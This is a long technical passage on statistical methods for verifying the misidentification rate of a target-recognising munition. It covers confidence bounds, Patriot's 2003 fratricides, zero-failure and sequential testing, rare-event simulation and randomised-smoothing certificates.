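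Suppose the munition's error rate of one in 1,000 came from 10 mistakes in 10,000 images of civilian vehicles. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.00048 to 0.0018. If the looks are independent and the other figures stay fixed, the chance of mistaking a given bus twice is between 1 in 4.3 million and 1 in 300,000, and the share of strikes that hit civilian vehicles is between about 1 in 36,000 and 1 in 2,400.

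When several rates are uncertain, the analyst needs confidence that all the intervals contain their true values. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, divide the permitted chance of error among the entries of the table. To be 95% confident in a table with nine entries, an analyst can allow each interval a 0.56% chance of missing its true value. This works whether or not the errors are related, but it widens every interval.

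Ignoring the intervals can give a plainly wrong answer, as Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*. They simulated a car that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle. They collected 181,000 images in 500 slow approaches and calculated how often the network detected the obstacle at each distance. The car then crashed in 330 of 500 runs from a higher speed.

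A model built from the measured detection rates alone never gave a range that contained the true probability of avoiding a crash, however finely the researchers divided up the distances. Adding confidence intervals fixed this only when the distance bands were narrow, because detection rates can change a lot within a wide band. When the researchers widened the intervals to allow for that change, the model's range contained the true probability every time. They estimated the extra width from a fitted curve, and their guarantee depends on that width being large enough. Caution is also needed because successive images from one approach look much alike, so 181,000 of them contain less information than the same number of independent images.

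Wide intervals can also make a correct answer useless. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues modelled a simulated vehicle that steers towards a point it can locate only roughly. The vehicle succeeded in every test run under the original conditions, but PRISM could only bound its chance of success between 58% and 100%. The munitions directorate of the US Air Force Research Laboratory helped fund the work.

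The guarantee also depended heavily on how finely the researchers divided up the map. In a side experiment, halving the width of the squares raised the guaranteed chance of success from 3.6% to 99.98%. A low guarantee may therefore result from a coarse model rather than an unreliable vehicle.

Scarbro and Mangal also use the intervals during operation, in a "shield" that blocks actions which are not safe enough. Their worked example can be adapted to the munition. Suppose earlier evidence puts the probability that a vehicle is a troop carrier between 40% and 60%. The network then labels the vehicle "military", as it does for 70–90% of troop carriers and 20–40% of buses. Updating with Bayes' rule gives a probability between 54% and 87%. If the munition may dive only when that probability is at least 60%, the shield blocks the dive, because the lower end of the range is below 60%. The version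 with a full guarantee was too slow for their largest test model.

All these intervals apply only to the conditions in which the images were collected. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) prints part of TaxiNet's confusion matrix for dark images. In that part, the network misread the angle of a correctly aligned aircraft 621 times and read both its position and angle correctly only 499 times.

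### What is exact and what is estimated

With sound bounds, the calculation gives a practically exact failure probability for the model. The error rates, the mix of traffic and the independence of the two looks are inputs that come from outside the model.

Some of these inputs affect the result much more than others. In the munition's chain, the uncertainty left by a test on 10,000 images changes the share of wrongful strikes by a factor of three or four in either direction. If a tenth of the errors are common to both looks, the share changes by a factor of 100, and a confidence interval based on single images does not account for this.

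Assuming that errors on separate looks are independent can also make a small test look far more powerful than it is. Suppose the network makes no mistakes on 10,000 images of different civilian vehicles. The error rate for one look is then below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, and squaring that bound gives about 1 in 11 million for two looks. If testers instead ran the whole two-look procedure on 10,000 civilian vehicles and saw no wrongful decision to dive, they could claim only that the error rate is below 3 in 10,000. The first bound is more than 3,000 times lower only because it assumes independence, which the images did not test.

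Testers could check the assumption by filming each vehicle twice and counting how often the network repeats a mistake on the second look. But a network that errs once in 1,000 looks would make only about ten mistakes on the first look at 10,000 civilian vehicles. Even if it got all ten right on the second look, the true repeat rate could be as high as 26%. The chance that both looks are wrong could then be as high as 2.6 in 10,000, only slightly below the bound from testing the whole procedure directly.

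## What does one misidentification per million engagements mean, and how many tests would show it?

An error rate of one in a million per vehicle inspected can mean a far higher rate per engagement, as with the munition on the road out of town. Nobody can calculate how many tests a claim of "one in a million" needs until they specify the denominator.

### Per vehicle, per hour or per engagement

Suppose a munition examines 1,000 civilian vehicles for every valid target it attacks, and mistakes one civilian vehicle in a million for a target. Over 1,000 valid engagements, it will examine a million civilian vehicles and attack, on average, one of them, so about one engagement in 1,000 is a misidentification. To reduce that share to one in a million, the error rate per civilian vehicle would have to be one in a billion.

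A rate per hour looks different again. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the conversion. If a system handles *K* inputs an hour and fails on each with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *t* hours is

$$P = 1 - e^{-Kpt}$$

A network that receives ten camera images a second makes 36,000 classifications an hour. At one error per million images, the chance of at least one error in an hour's flight is 3.5% if errors are independent. But errors on successive images of the same vehicle would come in runs, so fewer than 3.5% of flights would contain an error.

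Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the right measure of reliability depends on how a system can do harm. A reactor's emergency shutdown system acts only when something else has gone wrong, so its engineers count failures per demand. For a system that controls a dangerous process all the time, a rate per hour makes more sense. For an airliner's flight controls, a rate per flight may be better, because dangerous failures are most likely at take-off and landing.

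"One misidentification per million engagements" is an average rate per engagement, the figure a commander needs when deciding whether to launch the munition. A family driving out of town would instead want to know the error rate per vehicle. At the stated rate, a million engagements have a 37% chance of producing no misidentification and a 26% chance of producing two or more. A force that makes 10,000 engagements has a 1% chance of at least one.

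Littlewood and Strigini do similar arithmetic for civil aircraft. Even a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours leaves about a 10% chance of such a failure over the 30-year life of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, and each aircraft has many systems that could cause one.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army used it to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. It operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. Patriot units twice shot down coalition aircraft, killing three crew members. The system had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

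In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, the Army researcher Hawley (2007) counted 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. He called the resulting rate of 18% unacceptable. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, instead considered how many chances there were for a misidentification. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights over 30 days, with about 60 Patriot fire units on the ground. The possible observations of friendly aircraft were therefore "in the millions", so even a very unlikely failure could cause a death.

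| Denominator | Number | Misidentifications |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements by US Patriot units | 11 | 1 in 5.5 |
| Coalition flights | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Pairings of a flight with a fire unit | 2.46 million | 1 in 1.2 million |

The last row is rough because it multiplies 41,000 by 60, although many fire units never had a given aircraft in view and others may have tracked the same one repeatedly. Counting only the roughly 40 American units gives 1 in 820,000. Still, a manufacturer could have described Patriot's record as about one error per million observations, even though nearly one in five of its shots was at a friendly aircraft.

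The base rate explains the gap, as it did for the two roads earlier. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. It thought an automatic protocol suited a heavy missile attack, when a much larger share of objects on the radar would be hostile. Over Iraq almost everything in the sky was friendly, and the Board recommended giving the operators more control.

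### Errors that come in clusters

Hawley reports that operational tests before the war had shown Patriot's automated logic misclassifying the objects it tracked. Software upgrades did not fully fix this, and the crews' training did not cover it. Such a fault is present in every fire unit that runs the same software. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft also performed very poorly across the whole force, as it had in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had put enough effort into fixing it.

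Software does not wear out. Butler and Finelli write that its design faults are there from the start, and that failures look random only because the inputs arrive unpredictably. A paint scheme that fools one munition's network fools every copy of that network, so a fleet's errors tend to occur together, when the munitions encounter the input that triggers them.

Suppose two munitions each average one misidentification per million engagements, and each campaign involves 10,000 engagements. Munition A errs at random, so about one campaign in 100 contains a wrongful strike, nearly always just one. Munition B errs only on one type of aid lorry, which appears in one campaign in 1,000, and in that campaign the fleet destroys ten of them. Both average ten wrongful strikes per 1,000 campaigns. But a test that draws all its traffic from a single campaign will almost certainly contain no such lorry,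 and without one it cannot reveal B's fault, however many trials it includes.

Having a second network from another supplier confirm each target would help less than one might hope. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. On average a version failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if they had failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini suggest one reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input on which one version fails is probably hard for the rest too.

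Testing can easily miss this. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two of them would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, testers could run the system for a hundred years and would probably never see it happen.

### The zero-failure formula

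If a munition misidentifies a target with probability *p* in each engagement, the chance that *n* independent engagements contain no misidentification is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% confidence bound after *n* such engagements is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If testers see exactly one misidentification, they have to add the chance of that result as well, and the bound solves

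$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05$$

| To show, with 95% confidence, a rate below | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Time for the failure-free test at 100 trials a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | Under a day |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 300 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 82 years |

Thirty firings without a misidentification, which would be a respectable result for an expensive missile, show only that the rate is below about 9.5%.

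A munition that only just meets the requirement, with a true rate of exactly one in a million, will nearly always fail the test, because it has only a 5% chance of getting through 3.0 million trials without a mistake. At one in two million, the chance of passing is 22%, and at one in ten million it is 74%. To be likely to pass, a weapon must therefore be many times better than the requirement. The National Academies' *Upgrading Statistical Methods for Testing and Evaluation*, a committee's review of American weapons testing, recommends giving decision-makers these probabilities whenever a pass-or-fail test informs the decision to buy.

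The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and running more of them per day doesn't make them so. Suppose testers run the 3.0 million trials at 1,000 a day, over about 3,000 days. If the light or the choice of vehicles makes all of a day's trials succeed or fail together, the test contains only 3,000 independent results, which support a bound of one in 1,000.

Measuring errors per vehicle instead of per engagement doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed. A team could test the munition on film of passing traffic, without firing it. But if the munition examines 1,000 civilian vehicles per engagement, the team has to show an error rate below one in a billion vehicles, which takes 3.0 billion vehicles without a mistake. Testing 3.0 million realistic engagements would cover the same amount of traffic, but range trials with one tank and two parked lorries would leave out nearly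 all of it.

### When the test produces failures

A test with some failures can still give a bound, and testers often report an interval with a lower end as well. The usual exact method is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which its two inventors published in 1934. To find the upper end after *x* failures in *n* trials, testers raise *p* until a result of *x* or fewer failures would happen only 2.5% of the time. To find the lower end, they reduce *p* until *x* or more failures would happen only 2.5% of the time. In symbols,

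$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{n-k}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{n-k}=0.025$$

For Patriot's two misidentifications in 11 engagements, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3% to 52%. Eleven engagements are too few to tell whether Patriot would misidentify one target in 44 or one in two under the same conditions. Even this wide interval assumes the engagements were independent, which is doubtful because the same faulty logic may have affected all of them.

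The method's interval misses the true value at most 5% of the time, whatever that value is, but it is usually somewhat wider than necessary. Because the method splits the 5% between the two ends, it also gives a higher upper limit than the zero-failure formula. For 30 firings without a failure, the limit is 11.6% instead of 9.5%. Both figures are correct, so a reviewer comparing two reports has to check which convention each used.

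The National Academies committee wanted every test estimate to come with such an interval, normally at 90 or 95% confidence. It gave the example of a missile with an estimated hit rate of 85% and an interval from 65 to 92%. An official who sees only the 85% may approve the missile without asking whether it would still be worth buying if it hit 65% of the time.

Developers who find a misidentification will usually want to retrain the network before they continue testing. Retraining produces a different program, so strictly the count of failure-free trials goes back to zero. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

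Engineers have models that use the whole history of a program under repair to predict its current reliability, but further testing brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system. By the 40th failure, after 6,380 units of test time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th, it was 1,054 units, less than a fourfold improvement for almost 12 times as much testing. Returns diminish because the faults that often cause failures show up early, and those that remain cause failures only rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

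### Deciding as the results come in

Adjusting the test plan as results arrive can weaken the statistical guarantee. Suppose testers intend to stop after 3.0 million trials if there have been no misidentifications but, if there has been one, to continue to 4.7 million and claim the same bound if no more occur. Either test alone would pass a munition with a true rate of one in a million 5% of the time. The combined plan gives that munition two chances to pass, which raises the figure to 7.6%.

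A sequential test allows for this from the start. In the version that Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, testers name a rate they would be happy with, *p*₀, and one they would reject, *p*₁. After each trial they update a running score that measures how much better *p*₁ explains the results than *p*₀ does. After *n* trials with *x* failures it is

$$L = x\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (n-x)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

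Let *p*₀ be one in ten million and *p*₁ one in a million, and let the testers accept about a 5% risk of each kind of wrong decision. Every misidentification then adds 2.30 to the score, and every million trials without one subtracts 0.90. The testers accept the munition when the score falls to −2.94 and reject it when the score reaches +2.94. With no misidentifications, they accept it after 3.3 million trials. One misidentification delays acceptance by 2.6 million trials. If two occur within the first 1.8 million trials, the testers reject the munition.

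A fixed-length test with the same limits on error would need 6.3 million trials, and the munition could pass with up to two misidentifications. The sequential test takes about 4.2 million trials on average if the munition's error rate is *p*₀, and 2.5 million if it is *p*₁. The saving is much larger for a far worse munition. One that errs in one engagement in 1,000 will probably be rejected after a few thousand trials.

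However, no stopping rule can approve a good weapon quickly. If testers accepted a munition after one million trials without a misidentification, a munition with a true rate of one in a million would pass at least 37% of the time. To keep that chance to 5%, any rule must require at least 3.0 million trials without a misidentification before acceptance.

### Statistical model checking

Few armed forces could stage 3.0 million engagements, but a computer might simulate them. In statistical model checking, a team writes a property such as "the munition never dives on a civilian vehicle", runs a simulated engagement many times with random traffic, and has a program mark each run as a pass or fail. The team can then apply any of the methods above to the results, including Wald's test.

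This method can run the neural network itself on simulated images, whereas probabilistic model checking replaces the network with a table of error rates. The number of runs depends on how rare the failure is and how the team chooses its sample size, not on how many states the simulation has.

One common way to choose it wastes an enormous amount of effort on rare failures. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an observed failure rate falls more than ε below the true one:

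$$P(p > \hat{p} + \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Here *p̂* is the share of runs that failed. Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives *n* = ln 20 / (2ε²). With ε equal to one in a million, *n* is 1.5 × 10¹² runs, or 500,000 times as many as the zero-failure formula requires. A computer that completes 1,000 runs a second would need about 47 years for these runs, compared with 50 minutes for the number required by the zero-failure formula.

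The two answers differ because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible failure rate, including 50%, where results vary most from sample to sample. A failure that occurs once in a million runs produces far less variation, and the zero-failure formula uses that fact. A fixed margin of error is also a poor goal here, because an estimate of zero, give or take one in a million, gives only an upper bound on the failure rate.

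### Rates too low to test

Butler and Finelli wrote about aircraft, whose designers have often wanted a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testing one copy would take an average of 1.1 million years to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing cannot establish such rates.

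They allow an exception for slow systems that a computer can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 1.1 million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second, 32 years for one that handles one input an hour, and 16 days for one that handles one input a month. A munition that makes one decision to attack per flight is slow in this sense. If a computer could replay a whole engagement in a tenth of a second, 3.0 million replays would take three and a half days.

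Live firings cannot realistically demonstrate a rate of one misidentification per million engagements, but a computer could run enough trials. The difficulty is whether its replays resemble real engagements. Butler and Finelli also warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that somebody has to determine the right answer for each one. Determining it may take the most work when the images show vehicles whose legal status is uncertain.

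Littlewood and Strigini approach the problem through Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with what an observer believed beforehand. This answers a question that a confidence bound leaves open: how likely is the weapon to get through its next engagements without a mistake? For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of a further *t* hours without failure, after *t*₀ failure-free hours, is

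$$R = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

The same formula works for engagements when failures are rare. After 3.0 million engagements without a misidentification, such an observer would give a 75% chance that the next million will also have none. After 30 good firings, the observer would give only about an even chance that the next 30 will also be good.

An observer who starts with a favourable opinion of the system will end with a better reliability figure, but most of that figure comes from the opinion. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours before it fails. They found that this person would essentially have to believe it before the test began. Good engineering practice or a successful predecessor can justify some prior confidence, but in their view not nearly this much.

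Regulators have dealt with this in different ways. British nuclear guidance from 1991, cited by Littlewood and Strigini, did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 failure-free trials could support a claim of that size. The civil aviation guidelines of the time set no figure for software errors because their drafters did not trust any method of estimating them. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that another part of the standard recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. According to Littlewood and Strigini, military systems often have looser safety requirements than comparable civil ones because their designers must also protect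 the user from the enemy, which requires sophisticated technology.

The best-known calculation of this kind is for driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. They used the same zero-failure formula, with a mile in place of an engagement. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock mention that carmakers sometimes settle for 50% confidence when they test components. For one misidentification per million engagements, that would cut the failure-free trials from 3.0 million to about 693,000, but a system with exactly that error rate would have a 50% chance of passing the test.

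Measuring a rate takes far more driving than showing that it lies below a limit. Kalra and Paddock found that estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths. The same calculation for a munition that misidentifies one target per million engagements gives 96 million engagements, including 96 misidentifications. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, 5 billion miles would give only a 50% chance of showing that they were any safer.

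RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that it may be impossible to gauge the safety of driverless cars accurately until a great many are on the roads. Car companies can collect miles in ordinary service, but a munition's service record consists of engagements in war, where it may be very hard to find out afterwards what was in the targeted vehicle.

### How many trials weapon programmes run

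Real weapons tests run from a handful of trials to several hundred. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported four developmental flight missions for Patriot in the 2013 financial year. *Informing the Warfighter*, an article in the statistics magazine *CHANCE*, calls the operational test designed for the F-35 fighter, with 110 trials across nine types of mission, "a very large test". The National Academies committee looked at a test design for the Longbow Apache attack helicopter with 320 runs at night and 256 by day.

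| Test | Trials | 95% bound if no trial had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot flight missions, 2013 | 4 | 53% |
| F-35 operational test | 110 | 2.7% |
| Longbow Apache, night runs | 320 | 0.9% |
| Longbow Apache, all runs | 576 | 0.5% |

The bounds are hypothetical, because none of these tests was designed to measure misidentification, and a trial of an F-35 mission is very different from a munition's choice of target. They still indicate the scale of testing needed, since showing a rate of no more than one misidentification per million would take about 5,200 times as many trials as the whole Apache design. A bound for all conditions together can also hide a weakness in one of them. If the F-35 trials were divided evenly, each type of mission would get about 12, and 12 successes would support a bound no lower than 22%.

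*CHANCE* gives an example of such a weakness in a system that has to track a moving target. The system's average success rate revealed nothing unusual, but a statistical analysis that considered the target's size, its speed and the time of day together showed that the system did badly against large, fast targets at night.

Live tests are few because each one uses up a missile the fleet could have kept, and every shot at sea needs ships, a safe range and an aircraft to launch it. The US Navy considered halving the test shots for LRASM, an anti-ship missile that picks out one ship among many. Its test team argued against the cut after calculating that half the shots would be too few to reveal a mismatch between the real missile and the simulation that was to fill the gaps. Air Force Global Strike Command, which is responsible for American bombers and land-based nuclear missiles, has a worse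 version of this problem. In a request for research, *How to Derive Confidence in Reliability in Low-Density Critical Assets*, it says some stockpiles are too small to keep supplying weapons for tests. It expects that several years may pass without a live release and wants to know how its confidence should change in the meantime.

Small tests are still good at finding large faults. *CHANCE* describes a laser mine detector for helicopters that worked acceptably in clear water off Florida but did far worse than predicted in murky water. An air-launched decoy failed after rain in Guam got into its fuel bladder. Patriot's testers found the misclassification problem years before it killed anyone. Thirty trials have a 96% chance of exposing a fault that appears one time in ten, but a 0.003% chance of exposing one that appears once in a million.

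## Can simulation, rare-event sampling or proof reduce the number of tests?

With plain simulation, a team needs about 100 million simulated engagements to measure a rate of one misidentification per million with a standard error of 10%. That many runs would produce about 100 misidentifications, which is the number needed for that precision, much as in the earlier calculation for driverless cars. Nearly all of the runs would simulate ordinary buses in good light. Rare-event methods concentrate the runs on situations where the weapon is likely to fail, then correct the estimated rate for this oversampling.

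### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the team makes dangerous situations more common in the simulation than they are in use, and gives each failure less weight to compensate. Gao and Karniadakis (2026), in *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation*, describe this as drawing from a biased distribution that puts more probability where failures lie. If the team draws *N* inputs from a biased distribution *q* instead of the operational profile *Op*, its estimate of the failure probability is

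$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\,\frac{Op(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

As before, *I(x)* is 1 if the input causes a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The fraction is the weight, so an input that *q* makes 500 times too common gets a weight of 1/500.

Suppose heavy dust covers the road in one engagement in 1,000. The munition misidentifies its target one time in 1,000 in heavy dust and never otherwise, so the overall rate is one in a million. The team sets the simulator to produce heavy dust in half of its runs. In 200,000 runs, about 100,000 have dust and about 100 of those end in misidentification. Heavy dust is 500 times as common in the simulator as in real engagements, so each misidentification counts as 1/500. Together they count as 0.2, and 0.2 divided by 200,000 is one in a million. The standard error is again 10%, with one five-hundredth as many runs.

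The reduction in runs depends on knowing which conditions produce failures. Suppose the network also misclassifies a lorry loaded with drainpipes as a rocket launcher, always in clear air, in four engagements per million. The true failure rate is now five in a million. There is a 67% chance that the 100,000 runs in clear air contain no such misclassification. The team would then still report one in a million with an error of about 10%, and nothing in its data would show that this was too low.

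Adaptive methods use early runs to find where failures occur, but they can then sample too heavily around those failures and miss others. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) tested several methods on a two-variable problem with three separate failure regions, using 100 million plain samples as the reference. A method that rarely sampled far from known failures missed the third region and gave a clearly biased estimate. To prevent this, the paper proposes a sampling distribution that continues to include more distant inputs. Plain sampling can reveal the error on a problem this small, but a team able to run that many samples for its munition wouldn't need importance sampling.

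### Multilevel splitting

Splitting reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. The team needs a measure of how close a simulated engagement has come to a misidentification, such as the highest "military" score the network has given a civilian vehicle so far. It then sets six levels, the last of which is the misidentification itself, so that about a tenth of the runs that reach one level also reach the next.

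1. The team starts 1,000 simulated engagements. About 100 reach the first level, and the simulator saves its complete state at that moment.
2. From those saved states, the team starts 1,000 new runs with fresh random numbers. About 100 reach the second level.
3. It repeats this up to the sixth level and multiplies the six observed fractions. If each is one in ten, the product is one in a million.

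If the runs are independent, the relative standard error is about

$$\sqrt{6\times\frac{1-0.1}{0.1\times 1000}} \approx 0.23$$

With 6,000 runs, the team can estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million event to within about 23%. To get within 10%, it needs 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in total, compared with 100 million plain runs.

The formula understates the error, because the 1,000 runs in each stage descend from about 100 saved states and so resemble one another. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026), which applies splitting to communication networks, claims an unbiased estimate only under ideal independent sampling. The score also has to rise gradually on the way to a failure. If drainpipes make the network's score jump from nearly zero to certainty in one frame, the runs that reach the first level provide no information about drainpipes.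 Choosing good levels is a smaller problem, because adaptive versions set each level from the runs. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) explains that they typically do this by keeping a fixed fraction of the runs, those that have advanced furthest.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied splitting to the properties that formal verification tries to prove. A single input to a network has no sequence of events to restart, so they varied the input itself. They drew 10,000 random inputs, kept the 10% closest to violating the property, and copied these until they had 10,000 again. They then moved each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that took it further from a violation than the cutoff for that 10%.

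The first test used a small network that predicts from six numbers whether two cars will collide. Of the 500 properties tested, 172 had violations. Splitting found violations of all 172 and returned zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs missed the violations of eight properties and took about three minutes per property, compared with three seconds for splitting. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, the two methods agreed wherever plain sampling was practical.

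With 1,000 small random steps for each of 10,000 copies, every level takes ten million evaluations of the network. A one-in-a-million event therefore takes about 60 million evaluations, not far below what plain sampling needs. The difference is much larger for rarer events. At one in a billion, nine levels take 90 million evaluations, while plain sampling needs about 100 billion for a 10% error. Webb and colleagues found that reducing the steps to as few as 100 made little difference on this problem.

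An estimate of zero is weaker than a proof, because the program stops and returns zero once its running estimate falls below a chosen threshold. Webb and colleagues warn that the method may not suit a system with an effective adversary, who can choose inputs too rare for random sampling to find. They also drew inputs uniformly from the permitted range, regardless of how often those inputs occur in use.

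More recent work tries to combine the two approaches. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) uses adaptive importance sampling within a sequence of nested stages to handle several failure regions at once. Other methods replace a slow simulator with a fast approximation, called a surrogate. The surrogate's errors can bias the estimate of a very small failure probability unless further sampling corrects them.

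Whatever sampling method the team uses, its estimate describes the simulator. If the simulator never includes a lorry loaded with drainpipes, no sampling method will show how the network responds to one. The team does save computing time, which matters most when each run is slow. At a minute per run, 100 million runs would take 190 years, and 32,400 would take 22.5 days. Splitting doesn't replace live firings, since nobody can stop a real munition halfway through its dive and restart it ten times from that point. The team still needs some firings to check the simulator, and bounding the gap between simulator and field is a separate problem.

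### Certificates that may be false

Some certificates of a network's robustness are themselves statistical. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, which works on networks of any size. A program adds random noise to every pixel of a photograph, has the network classify the noisy copy, repeats this thousands of times and takes the most frequent answer. That majority vote is a new classifier, and it changes only gradually as the photograph changes. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network gives the winning answer for a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, the vote stays the same for every image within a distance of

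$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts the share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Nobody can compute *p* exactly, so the program calculates a lower bound. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which uses the method to harden programs that recognise known images, describes the usual steps. The program first picks the winning answer from a batch of noisy copies. It then counts how often the network gives that answer on a second, independent batch of *N* copies, and uses the Clopper–Pearson method to turn the count into a lower bound on *p*. The probability that this bound is too high is at most α. If all *N* copies agree, the bound is α^(1/*N*). With α at one in 1,000 and 10,000 copies in agreement, *p* is at least 0.9993, and the vote is stable out to 3.2σ.

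So each certificate has up to a 1-in-1,000 chance of being false. This hardly changes the average accuracy a developer measures. If the program certifies 6,000 of 10,000 test images, the correction in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) lowers the figure from 60% to 59.9%, at 95% confidence. But if a munition's software computes a certificate before every dive, the guarantee allows up to 1,000 false certificates in a million decisions. A false certificate need not lead to a wrongful strike, but a certificate with up to a 1-in-1,000 chance of being false cannot by itself support a claimed error rate of one in a million.

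The program can cut the risk of a false certificate from one in 1,000 to one in a million, and keep the same bound on *p*, by doubling the copies to 20,000. A risk of one in a billion takes 30,000 copies. This works because the bound depends on the logarithm of α divided by *N*, and the logarithm of one in a million is only twice that of one in 1,000. If the program stays at 10,000 copies, cutting the risk to one in a million shrinks the stable distance only from 3.2σ to 3.0σ.

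The certificate has limits that more copies don't remove. It shows only that the vote is stable, so a bus that the network consistently mistakes for a troop carrier will still get a strong certificate. It also applies only to the vote, so it doesn't cover a munition that runs the plain network in flight. Even the outcome of the vote is known only with high probability, as *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) points out. Anyone claiming to refute a certificate must therefore show that the wrong answer wins by a clear margin, because a single batch of noise could produce it by chance.

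### From local checks to a failure probability

Results about single photographs add up to a failure probability only if somebody weights them by the operational profile.

This is simplest when a proof covers most of the profile. Suppose engineers have proved that a drone's collision-avoidance network gives acceptable advice on a region containing 99.9% of the inputs it meets in use. They record 3.0 million inputs in the field, and a computer finds that all but about 3,000 fall in that region. If the network also handles those 3,000 correctly, the engineers have the same evidence as 3.0 million failure-free tests, provided that the proof's assumptions hold. They still have to collect all 3.0 million recordings, but they have to work out the right answer for only about 3,000. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) describes a program that divides the work in a similar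 way. It uses proof techniques to enclose every input that might violate a property, then importance sampling to estimate how much of the enclosed region does violate it.

Zhao and colleagues built a method for classifiers that nobody can prove correct on most of their inputs. Their main example is a network that classifies points on a square.

1. They divide the square into 250 × 250 cells, each narrower than the smallest gap between data points of different classes, so that every cell should have a single right answer.
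2. They estimate how often inputs fall in each cell by replacing every recorded point with a small hill of probability and adding up the hills.
3. They draw random points in each cell and count how many the network gets wrong.
4. They multiply each cell's error rate by its share of the profile and add the results.

The network got 1.8% of its test points wrong, but its estimated error probability was 0.489% because it was reliable in most of the cells where the test set had few points. The published upper bound at 97.5% confidence is 0.490%, which looks too low. The calculation appears to add 1.96 times the figure listed as the variance, but the method's formula uses the square root of the variance. Unless the column is mislabelled, the bound should be about 0.88%.

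Images are much harder because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Dividing ten dimensions as finely as the square would give about 10²⁴ cells, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions. Zhao and colleagues used a second network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, divided that smaller space into cells, and checked only the most common ones with the splitting method of Webb and colleagues. They estimated an error probability of 3.7% for handwritten digits, compared with 2.4% on the ordinary test set, and 23.4% for small colour photographs, compared with 8.5%. The photograph check covered 23,000 cells at 6.74 seconds each, or about 43 hours of computing. They gave no confidence bound for either estimate.

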